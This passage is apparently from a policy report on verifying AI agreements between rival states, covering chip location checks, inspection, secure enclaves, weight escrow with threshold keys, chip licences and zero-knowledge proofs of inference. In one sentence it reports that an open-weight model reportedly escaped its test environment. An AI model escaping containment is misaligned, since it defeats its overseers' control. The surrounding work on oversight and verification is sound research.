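Members of Congress did introduce the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

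One method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the device that signed the number is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The check can't locate the device more precisely than that. It also depends on the signing key staying in the chip, because a smuggler who had copied the key could leave a small device in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

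The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

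In November, Congress was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act, with final text due in December. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose inspections instead of location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a personal reading of the bill, Rehman (2026) objects that it calls these inspections "periodic" but does not require them to be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

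Nvidia has started some tracking without waiting for the law. Since 30 November 2026, it has required emerging cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are where they should be.

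This doesn't contradict what Nvidia said in 2025, because software that a customer knowingly installs is not a hidden back door, but the distinction might not reassure a Chinese official. According to Newsroom America, Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. To a foreign buyer, a licence that Washington can withhold is close to a kill switch. Such measures may help against smuggling, but they make American chips less likely to serve as shared hardware for an arms agreement.

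Harack and colleagues point out that, under a treaty, A could run the licensing system for its own chips as long as B could see which licences A issued. Location checks could also report only a rough area, so that B wouldn't learn exactly where A's military computers are.

### What a laboratory can learn from a finished chip

Inspectors can find an undeclared antenna or an extra component on a circuit board. They can also compare a new chip's speed with that of known chips to see whether its maker understated it. The circuits inside a chip are much harder to check.

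A laboratory can reconstruct a chip's circuit by scanning the top layer with an electron microscope, stripping it off and repeating the process with each layer below. Companies already do this to find manufacturing faults and settle intellectual property disputes. Baker and colleagues divide the inspection into two steps, comparing the chip with the layout its maker has disclosed and then comparing that layout with the underlying design. Inspectors still have to find out whether the design itself contains a back door.

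Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about leading chips. They know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and consider it unclear whether even destructive imaging would work on a whole chip. A and B would also have to use chips that nobody has taken apart, and no known method can prove that two chips are identical.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem. If A has altered 1% of its chips, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Destroying and imaging 300 chips therefore finds at least one altered chip with about 95% probability, provided the laboratory can recognise the alteration. This is true whether A has 20,000 chips or 200,000. At $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratory work.

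Sampling hardly helps if a single altered chip is enough to expose secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of one chip that lets an outsider into a group of chips handling unencrypted secrets. If A has 200,000 chips and one is altered, a sample of 300 has a 0.15% chance of including it. To get a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to sample, and so destroy, 190,000 chips.

The work could also be slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of the chip and stripping each down to a different layer, so that microscopes can scan all the layers at once. But this assumes the copies are alike, which the inspectors doubt. If the alteration shows in only one of 100 layers and the inspectors scan one random layer of each chip, they need about 30,000 chips, at a cost of $900 million, to keep the same 95% chance of finding it. Scanning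 every layer of one small part, such as the block that holds the keys, would be cheaper.

Some alterations are also hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the wiring looking normal. A year later, a Japanese team showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes with the right technique. But B couldn't learn from even a perfect picture of the circuit whether the maker had kept a copy of the chip's key.

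### One side's chips, or both

The simplest choice is to use one side's chips, but the other side then has the same worries as when its rival hosts the enclave. Even chips bought from a domestic company can depend on foreign ones. Nvidia's leading chips, for example, are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC with equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

A and B could instead each bring a machine with its own root of trust, run the same test on both and accept the result only if they match. The odds are the same as for an audit on two makers' enclaves. If each root has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that both fail and give a false result, and a 19% chance that at least one fails and causes a leak. A third root would cut the chance of a false result to 0.1% but raise the chance of a leak to 27%.

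The 1% figure holds only if the two roots fail independently. AMD and Hygon processors come from rival countries but descend from a common design, so they could share flaws that predate the split. A 5% chance of a common flaw that breaks both would raise the chance of a false result from 1% to about 6%.

The 19% figure applies only if a compromised machine can send the secrets out. If both machines are in a room that nothing but the agreed verdict can leave, a compromised chip may read the weights but cannot send them out. A and B can then destroy every part with a memory before anyone opens the room. For the running example, two machines in a neutral data centre look like the best choice, although secrecy then depends entirely on the room.

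The two machines may round numbers differently, so a few answers may not match word for word. A and B should therefore compare the verdicts and, if those disagree, treat the result as unclear and run another test.

Extra roots of trust carry less risk on equipment that has no access to the secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each monitoring channel, such as power use or network traffic, its own root. A cheat would then have to falsify all the channels consistently. A power meter that reports only averages would reveal very little about the weights, even if it were compromised.

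### Open designs

Several groups publish the designs of the small security chips, or parts of chips, that hold keys and check software at startup. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched one such project, OpenTitan, in 2019. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open chip designs until learning how many companies support them, and notes that some designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

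Chinese researchers publish designs too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has released Penglai, an enclave system for processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set whose governing body is in Switzerland. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has published XiangShan, a RISC-V processor. Both American and Chinese engineers can study these designs and OpenTitan.

B can't learn from a published design what is in the actual chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. A maker could include a flawless copy of Caliptra but connect the important circuits to something else, so inspectors would have to trace the wiring around the Caliptra block as well as the block itself.

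The maker also usually has the authority to sign updates to a chip's internal software, and could use it to replace trustworthy software with something else. A and B would need a way to revoke that authority. Some startup code is permanent, so nobody can fix a flaw in it later. Whoever installs the secret keys can copy them, even if the rest of the design is open.

### Older chips made under joint watch

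Watching the chips being made would answer more of these doubts. For leading chips, however, it would expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from the companies and their governments. Observers would need a way to monitor production without learning those secrets, and nobody has one yet.

Chips made with older manufacturing methods are much easier to inspect. Intel's original Pentium, from 1993, had about 3.1 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The engineer Ken Shirriff has published explanations of individual Pentium circuits, based on photographs of the chip. A and B could order a batch of simple chips from an old factory, watch every step together, choose some at random to destroy and image, and keep the rest under joint seal.

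Such a chip is far too slow to run the model. At 100 million operations per second, it would take more than half an hour to produce one token from a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Producing 400 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 50 years. But the jointly made chip could compare hashes, check signatures or cut the power to a faster machine, so it could guard an ordinary AI chip that did the computing.

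### Guards beside the AI chip

A 2024 proposal by James Petrie and colleagues, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, uses a more capable guard. The guard is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a case designed to reveal tampering. It monitors what enters and leaves the chip and applies rules that the parties have agreed on. A and B then have to trust the guard and the case but not the AI chip, which can be an existing product with a secret design.

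The amount of data makes this difficult. Baker and colleagues estimate that AI chips exchange on the order of a terabyte of data per second with each other and with their memory, over connections that are often proprietary and hard to modify. Connections between servers are slower and easier to reach, but at 100 gigabytes per second they would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The guard would have to examine the data immediately or keep only random samples.

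The enclave also encrypts the data that the guard needs to read. A could give the guard the encryption keys on hardware that A supervises, or turn the encryption off in normal operation. Baker and colleagues say that even if the guard can read the data, nobody has worked out how to use it to prove that a group of chips ran only the declared code.

This work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 140 AI chips at $30,000 each. They expected another $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms.

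### Doing without a mutually trusted chip

In Cankaya's audit room, each party relies only on its own computers, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Relying on its own computers is still difficult for a party, because the fast AI chips needed for the work are complicated and may come from a supplier it distrusts.

The design therefore gives each party a small, simple checking device as well as a fast machine. Suppose A records that a certain model and prompt produced a certain answer. B's checking device withholds the answer and passes only the model and prompt to B's fast machine. The fast machine repeats the computation, and the checking device compares the result with the recorded answer. Someone who had tampered with the fast machine could make it return a wrong answer, but could not easily make it confirm a false record, because it never receives the recorded answer.

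A and B need to inspect only the parts that control where data can go, such as optical splitters, one-way fibres and sealed cases. These parts have no software and hold no keys. If inspectors distrust a splitter, they can swap it for a spare and take it to a laboratory without anyone losing an expensive chip.

This is probably the most realistic plan for monitoring large data centres in the near future, because it works with existing hardware. But it does not cover chips that A has never declared, so A and B would still need some form of chip tracking, the kind of measure that China objected to in 2025.

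Chips can be tracked without electronics. Harack and colleagues mention a registry that uses adhesive glitter and photographs. Inspectors would put glitter on each chip and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy, then compare the photograph with the chip at later inspections. The method needs no secret key and sends no signal, but inspectors have to visit the chips, and millions already exist. Inspectors also have to record each chip before A can hide it, preferably when it leaves the factory.

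### Research that rivals could share

Joint work on verification mostly helps people confirm claims and, unlike many other kinds of AI research, does little to make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates it among the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country since 2017, so many of the personal contacts already exist.

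In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The two sides might also be able to share the design of a jointly made old chip, a one-way fibre link or a tamper-evident case without revealing anything sensitive. The same might be true of a method for getting identical answers from American and Chinese chips, if they had to share only the order of the additions and not the layout of the circuits.

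Small programs would also suit joint work. Baker and colleagues note that some open-source programs for isolating virtual machines have tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas the Linux operating system has millions. Engineers could try to prove mathematically that such a program meets its specification. Each government could then check the proof on its own computers without trusting the people who wrote it.

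The research should stay away from the layouts of leading chips, factory processes and the security systems of working data centres. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developing hardware checks could require deep knowledge of existing hardware, and that visits to data centres could reveal that hardware's weaknesses. Devices that work without knowledge of the AI chip's internals would avoid some of these risks. Publishing the research may also keep it outside American export rules, which generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain.

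A rival could also use the project to plant a back door in the shared design. Bucknall and colleagues recommend working in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Harack and colleagues add that the reward could rise with each new version of the design. The rewards should attract students, companies and researchers from other countries, but probably not an intelligence service, which may value a secret way into its rival's verification system far more than any prize.

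## Placing weights or keys in escrow

Suppose A's model passes the test in June and goes on sale, and the following February B's police find that it helped a terrorist group make a nerve agent. B accuses A of swapping the model after the test. A replies that it released the file that passed, but has since replaced and deleted it. Both sides still have the hash from June, but no file to compare it with. If A had left a copy with a third party in June, examiners could now check that copy against the hash, then run the group's prompts on it and see whether it gives the same answers the group received.

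Here the deposit preserves evidence. An escrow agent can also hold a model as security, releasing it to others if its owner breaks a treaty, or withhold a key that a model or chip needs to run.

### Evidence, hostage or brake

Proposals to hold copies of models as evidence require the least of the owner. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust that would supply AI developers with training data and could hold an encrypted copy of the resulting weights. The trust would send questions to the model on sale and check that the probabilities behind its answers matched those from the deposited copy. Under *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, states would give an international agency saved versions of certain models on request. The agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it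 found a violation, in which case it would send all parties enough information to judge the matter, though not necessarily the weights.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for using model weights as collateral. The nearest proposal is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which suggests that the United States could place money, other assets or AI chips with a third party and lose them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

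One of several proposals for withholding keys, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes nine founding countries building artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is open to doubt because a model normally has to be decrypted to run. Half the computing would be on American soil, so a government that seized a running data centre might not need the other countries' keys. The plan also gives every founder's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres, which may be the more useful protection.

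Harack and colleagues describe a way to lock a single new model until it has been checked. Hardware in A's data centre encrypts the finished weights with one key from each side, and the encrypted file goes to the neutral data centre for checking. If the model passes, B gives A its key. Until then A can't use a model it has paid to train, so it has a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly. B gains from delay, so it should have to leave its key with neutral holders, who would pass it to A after a favourable verdict or if B missed a deadline.

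The weights have to be locked before A has an unlocked copy, because A could otherwise run that copy without the key. This makes a brake much more intrusive than an evidence deposit, which needs no control over A's training computers.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which several companies each run one part of a model and nobody ever holds a complete copy. Random mathematical changes where the parts meet prevent anyone from assembling the whole model. The design assumes that most participants are honest. It also stops anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, so it is poorly suited to an agreement that depends on inspection.

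### Source code held for a customer

Software companies have used escrow for decades. For example, a hospital that depends on a small company's program may worry that the company will go bankrupt and nobody will be able to repair the program. The company therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and a contract lists the events that release it to the hospital, such as bankruptcy or an end to technical support. After a release, the hospital can usually use the code only to maintain its own system.

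The deposit may turn out to be useless. Without a test, the hospital may not discover that a component is missing until everyone who could supply it has left. A basic test shows only that the files open. In a better test, the agent compiles the code, installs the result and compares it with the product the customer uses. Escrow agents report that many of the deposits they examine are incomplete, though they also sell the tests and so have an interest in reporting problems.

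When a customer asks for the code, the agent typically tells the company and gives it about ten working days to object. If the company objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. The agent does not have to judge who is right, so it needs little expertise and antagonizes few people.

A and B could copy the tests, the list of events and the time to object, but they have no court that both must obey. A company can sue a hospital that leaks its source code, but A could do little about a rival state that had received its weights.

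### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authority. The National Security Agency designed it. The government split each chip's key into two parts, both of which the police would need, and gave one to a standards agency and the other to an office in the Treasury.

At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could work out that call's key if they had the chip's own key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits. A random block would therefore pass about once in 65,536 tries, and Blaze estimated that finding one would take about 42 minutes on average. Someone who sent such a block could still make encrypted calls, but the block would be meaningless,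 so the police could not decrypt those calls even if the escrowed keys had been kept safe.

A could defeat an evidence deposit in much the same way, by depositing the real weights and putting a different model on sale.

Clipper also found few buyers outside government, and the plan ended within a few years. Both key holders were part of the US executive branch, which did not reassure foreign customers, and the encryption method stayed secret until 1998. Anyone who disliked the arrangement could use other encryption software.

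### Splitting a key among five holders

Either of Clipper's two key holders could block access by losing its part of the key or refusing to hand it over. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had already published a way to avoid this in 1979, and it is now the standard threshold scheme.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person splitting it picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The first holder gets f(1), which is 12, or 1 modulo 11. The second gets f(2), which is 21, or 10 modulo 11. The other three get f(3), f(4) and f(5), which are 1, 7 and 6 modulo 11.

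When the first three holders meet, they calculate 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which is 3 − 30 + 1 = −26. Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders alone learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one formula of this kind fits both their shares.

Real schemes use far larger numbers. They also split the key, which fits on a slip of paper, rather than the weights, because each share is as long as the secret. Five shares of a two-terabyte model would take up ten terabytes.

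Now suppose that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed and a 5% chance of being corrupt, all independently.

| Holders needed | Chance that a proper release fails | Chance that corrupt holders can release the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five holders would leave B without its evidence about two times in five, although it looks safest to A. Three of five is a sensible compromise. It is slightly worse than the table shows, because a corrupt holder can also refuse to take part in a proper release, which raises the failure rate from 0.9% to about 2.4%. More holders would help. With the same odds for each holder, the six-of-nine rule in the AGI proposal would fail 0.8% of the time and allow a wrongful release about once in 900,000.

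These figures hold only if the holders are independent. A 2% chance that one government can order, bribe or infiltrate three of the five holders would be far greater than the 0.1% in the table. The holders should be in different countries, and neither A nor B should be able to choose three of them.

Anyone who collects three shares can reconstruct the key, so the holders should combine them only inside the sealed room where examiners will use the deposit. They should also practise on a dummy file, since A might have handed out shares that don't produce a working key.

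### From the deposit to its release

A could deposit an encrypted file of random numbers, and nobody would know until the weights were needed. A simple remedy in the running example is for the machine that tests the weights at the neutral data centre to encrypt them for the deposit before erasing them, so that the deposit is certain to be the model that passed. The deposit should also include the program and settings needed to run the model, for the same reason that software escrow agents compile the code they receive.

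The deposit also has to be current. Scher and Thiergart note that AI developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They think an audit trail might eventually show that one model differs from another by only a few small changes. Until then, A should make a new deposit whenever it changes the weights. Fifty versions a year would take up only 100 terabytes, so storage wouldn't be a problem.

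The parties must then specify in their agreement which event releases the deposit. Rival states have agreed on such a condition when the event was easy to observe. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could be released once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

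The AI proposals are much vaguer. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let the agency pause training that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, describes a treaty that would pause AI when AI safety institutes find its risks unacceptable. The institutes would be the judge, but "unacceptable" could mean almost anything until someone sets a numerical threshold. Forethought's proposal relies on a vote of the founding members and specifies no event that would trigger it.

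A and B could avoid some disputes by choosing release events that are hard to contest. The deposit might open if the model on sale fails to match the deposited one in two samples bought a week apart, or if A keeps examiners out for 14 days. An accusation like the one about the nerve agent needs a panel to judge the evidence, but the panel can use a fairly low standard of proof if only examiners will see the weights.

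A harsher consequence needs stronger evidence of a breach. Suppose A breaks the agreement in one year out of fifty, and an automatic trigger goes off in 90% of the years with a breach and 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of the alarms would then be real. Patell and Guest make the related point that the larger the penalty, the surer a state will want to be that its rival cannot fake the trigger.

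Parties can disagree as much about who may declare a breach as about the breach itself. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A participant with a permanent seat could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions alone. The United States tried to use this rule in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

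*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. If each had a veto, each could block a finding that it was in breach. For the running example, a panel with a majority from third countries would be better. The key holders should then check only that the panel's signed decision is genuine and leave the dispute to the panel, much as a software escrow agent leaves it to an arbitrator.

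A may want the evidence destroyed, and a third state may want to steal it. Keeping encrypted copies in several countries makes the evidence harder to destroy without making theft much easier, because a thief needs three shares of the key as well as a copy. But A could still block the release by destroying three shares. The agreement could treat an attack on a holder as a breach in itself, though B would have to prove who was responsible.

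The deposit needs an end date. B will want it kept long enough to cover any likely accusation, and A will want it deleted as soon as possible. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If open models catch up at a similar rate in other abilities, a two-year-old deposit would contain little that a thief couldn't download. A might therefore accept a rule that keeps each version for two years after A stops selling it.

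The holders end the deposit by destroying their shares. Nobody can prove that a holder kept no copy, but if three holders destroy every copy of theirs, the other two cannot rebuild the key.

If a holder leaves earlier, the others can make the old shares useless without changing the secret. In the example with the number 7, they add to each share the value of a new formula with no constant term, such as 4x + x². The five shares become 6, 0, 0, 6 and 7, which still give back 7. Combining the first holder's old share with the second and third holders' new ones gives 3.

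### Licences for chips

A government could also restrict computing power by withholding the licences that chips need to run at full capacity. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which each chip counts the work it has done and halts when it reaches the limit in its current licence, a message signed with a regulator's private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a way to pause even chips already in use, and lists forged licences as a major risk.

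The larger the licence, the longer the button takes to work. In 30 days, A's 10,000 chips from the earlier example, running at 40% of full speed, perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If A receives a month's allowance and then leaves the agreement, it can still finish a forbidden training run. With one day's allowance, it would get about a third of the way to the limit.

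Harack and colleagues compare three ways to run the licensing system. If A runs it and B watches, A can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If B runs it, A loses the use of its chips if it leaves, but B could also switch them off during an unrelated dispute. The third option is for each side to hold the licences for the other's chips, which Harack and colleagues liken to the mutual vulnerability behind nuclear deterrence. That might be stable, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to it now.

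The remaining option is to share the signing power among several holders through a threshold scheme. If all of them must sign, each has a veto. Harack and colleagues point out that if signing requires five keys kept in five places, destroying any one key would prevent all future licences. They say other voting rules deserve serious consideration but do not choose one.

If a licence needs daily renewal and each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable on any given day, a three-of-five rule would prevent renewal on about three days a year, and a five-of-five rule on about 150. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests letting chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, but A could then save them up before breaking the agreement. Harack and colleagues would make each chip answer a fresh cryptographic challenge before every renewal, so that A couldn't request licences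 early. A late request could lead to an inspection, but it would not prove much alone because AI chips often break down.

They also mention, as a very hypothetical idea, licences that set how fast a chip may run. B could then answer a minor breach by slowing A's chips by 5% instead of stopping them. Even so, chip licences are poorly targeted for the running example, because the rule concerns one model and the same chips may also be serving hospitals and banks.

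### Publishing the weights as a punishment

The threat of losing its weights might deter A, because they are expensive to make and impossible to get back. But in the running example, the most likely serious breach is that A releases a model that gives too much help with weapons of mass destruction. Publishing the weights in response would give that model to everyone, including people A had refused to serve.

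Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that cybersecurity researchers say escaped its test environment. A company that discovers such behaviour can repair or withdraw a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

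If the threat of publishing the model deters A, it never has to be carried out. But A may doubt that B would carry it out, because B would be exposed to the published model too. An automatic release would remove this doubt, but with the trigger described above, nearly three out of four releases would follow a false alarm. Giving the weights only to B would limit their spread, but it would reward B for making accusations.

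Publishing the model would do less harm if open models could already do the same things, but then A would have little to lose. Publication could make sense for a model that is valuable for something harmless, such as very good translation. A and B would have to be sure the model had no dangerous abilities, and after a breach B would stop believing A about that.

| Remedy | What A loses | Who else may suffer |
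|---|---|---|
| Examiners test the deposit in a sealed room | Some secrecy | Almost nobody |
| Holders stop renewing licences | Use of the model or chips for a time | Customers who rely on them |
| A forfeits money or chips held abroad | The property | Few people, unless others use the chips |
| B receives the weights | Its lead over B | Anyone B might threaten |
| Everyone receives the weights | All control over the model | Potentially everyone |

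Releasing the escrowed material to inspectors is the best way to settle the facts. Cankaya's audit room, like the one in *If you can't trust then verify*, lets B's computers repeat a calculation from files that A supplies. With a deposit, inspectors could do the same even if A refused to cooperate or claimed to have lost the file.

An inspection doesn't punish anyone, so the agreement needs a separate penalty. Making a cheating state forfeit property would avoid spreading a dangerous model, but Patell and Guest think the amount would be hard to set. A small sum won't deter a state that expects to gain a lot by cheating, and no government would agree to a huge one. Even a huge sum may come to seem small if AI makes the state much richer. Patell and Guest speculate that states could deposit things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

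Setting a return date also creates a problem, because A could behave well until it had its property back and then break the agreement. Patell and Guest think AI chips might avoid this, because A could keep using them remotely while they stayed abroad indefinitely, for example in a large neutral data centre. If a rule covers a single model, A and B could start with a smaller penalty, such as suspending sales of that model while examiners open the deposit.

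## When mathematical proofs can replace the intermediary

Party A can produce a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, and party B can check it on its own computers with software that B can write itself. They don't have to rely on a chip maker, as they would with an enclave, or on key holders, as they would with an escrow deposit. However, the proof can only cover claims that can be decided by arithmetic, such as "the weights behind this commitment gave this answer to this question".

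For years, such proofs were far too slow for any language model of concern. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which produces proofs for answers from a model with about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that these proofs could assure customers that they are getting the right model and help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

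### How A proves an answer

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system, which proves whole replies from Qwen2.5-32B, a public Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. The prover first commits to the weights by hashing them in small blocks, then hashing the hashes together until a short commitment is left. It can later reveal one block and show that it belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest.

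The prover also needs a version of the model that always gives the same result, because rounding can differ between two honest runs. Sable's version uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. B supplies a random number that determines every random choice the model makes between possible next words. Otherwise, A could rerun each of B's questions until the model gave a bad answer.

A then records every intermediate number and the equations that connect them. A expresses rounding as an equation with a remainder. To prove that 37 divided by 8 rounds to 5, A shows that 37 + 4 = 8 × 5 + 1 and that the remainder, 1, is between 0 and 7. 5 is the only whole number that leaves a remainder in that range. When a function has no simple equation, A shows that its input and output form a row in an agreed table.

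The record for a text of 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion numbers. B can't check them all, and A would not want B to see them, so the proof relies on random checks.

Most of a model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, multiplies the entries in each row of the second table by them, and adds the results. This gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 23. Multiplying the first table by these two numbers gives 63 and 143. Combining each row of A's claimed result with 1 and 2 in the same way also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If A had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 145 and the claim would have failed.

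Checking the product of two large tables takes much less work than computing it. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) needs on the order of *an* + *nb* equations to check an *a*-by-*n* table times an *n*-by-*b* table, while writing out every multiplication takes *anb*. If *a* is 1,000 and *n* and *b* are both 8,000, that is 72 million equations instead of 64 billion.

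B can't do this check directly because it would need the weights, so A turns its numbers into polynomials, the kind of formula used to split the escrow key among five holders. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. So if A's numbers break an equation anywhere, a check at one random point will almost certainly fail. Sable draws its points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, using a hash of what A has already committed to, so A can't adjust its numbers to suit them. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

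To make the proof zero-knowledge, A has to mask the values B sees with random numbers that don't affect the checks. Sable doesn't do this yet, so each of its proofs reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about the reply. By default it checks only one token. It can check every token, but only to a looser standard. It does not check random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid, so A could cut off a dangerous answer just before the useful part. Rivals would need a single system with both Sable's coverage and FlashProve's secrecy.

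### What the proofs cost

zkLLM (2024) is the starting point for language models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, at one pass per token. That estimate was too high, because once an answer exists, A can feed the whole text through the model and prove all the tokens together, as Sable does.

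| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 0.02 seconds per token | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds per token, in batches of 24 texts | 18.8 MB |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes 2.4 seconds. Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The figures for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg, who works for the company MoonMath.ai. Those two systems each ran on a single graphics chip, but the chips were of different kinds. Without a graphics chip, proving is still slow even for tiny models. *Infrastructure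 for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters on 24 processor threads.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still put proofs at thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. This is a large improvement, but an enclave typically slows a model by only a few per cent.

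Some designs save work by checking a random sample of the computation. Proofs in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* take about 12 milliseconds to check, but each one includes some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampling to a 70-billion-parameter model, also without zero knowledge. A small sample can't establish that the whole run was correct.

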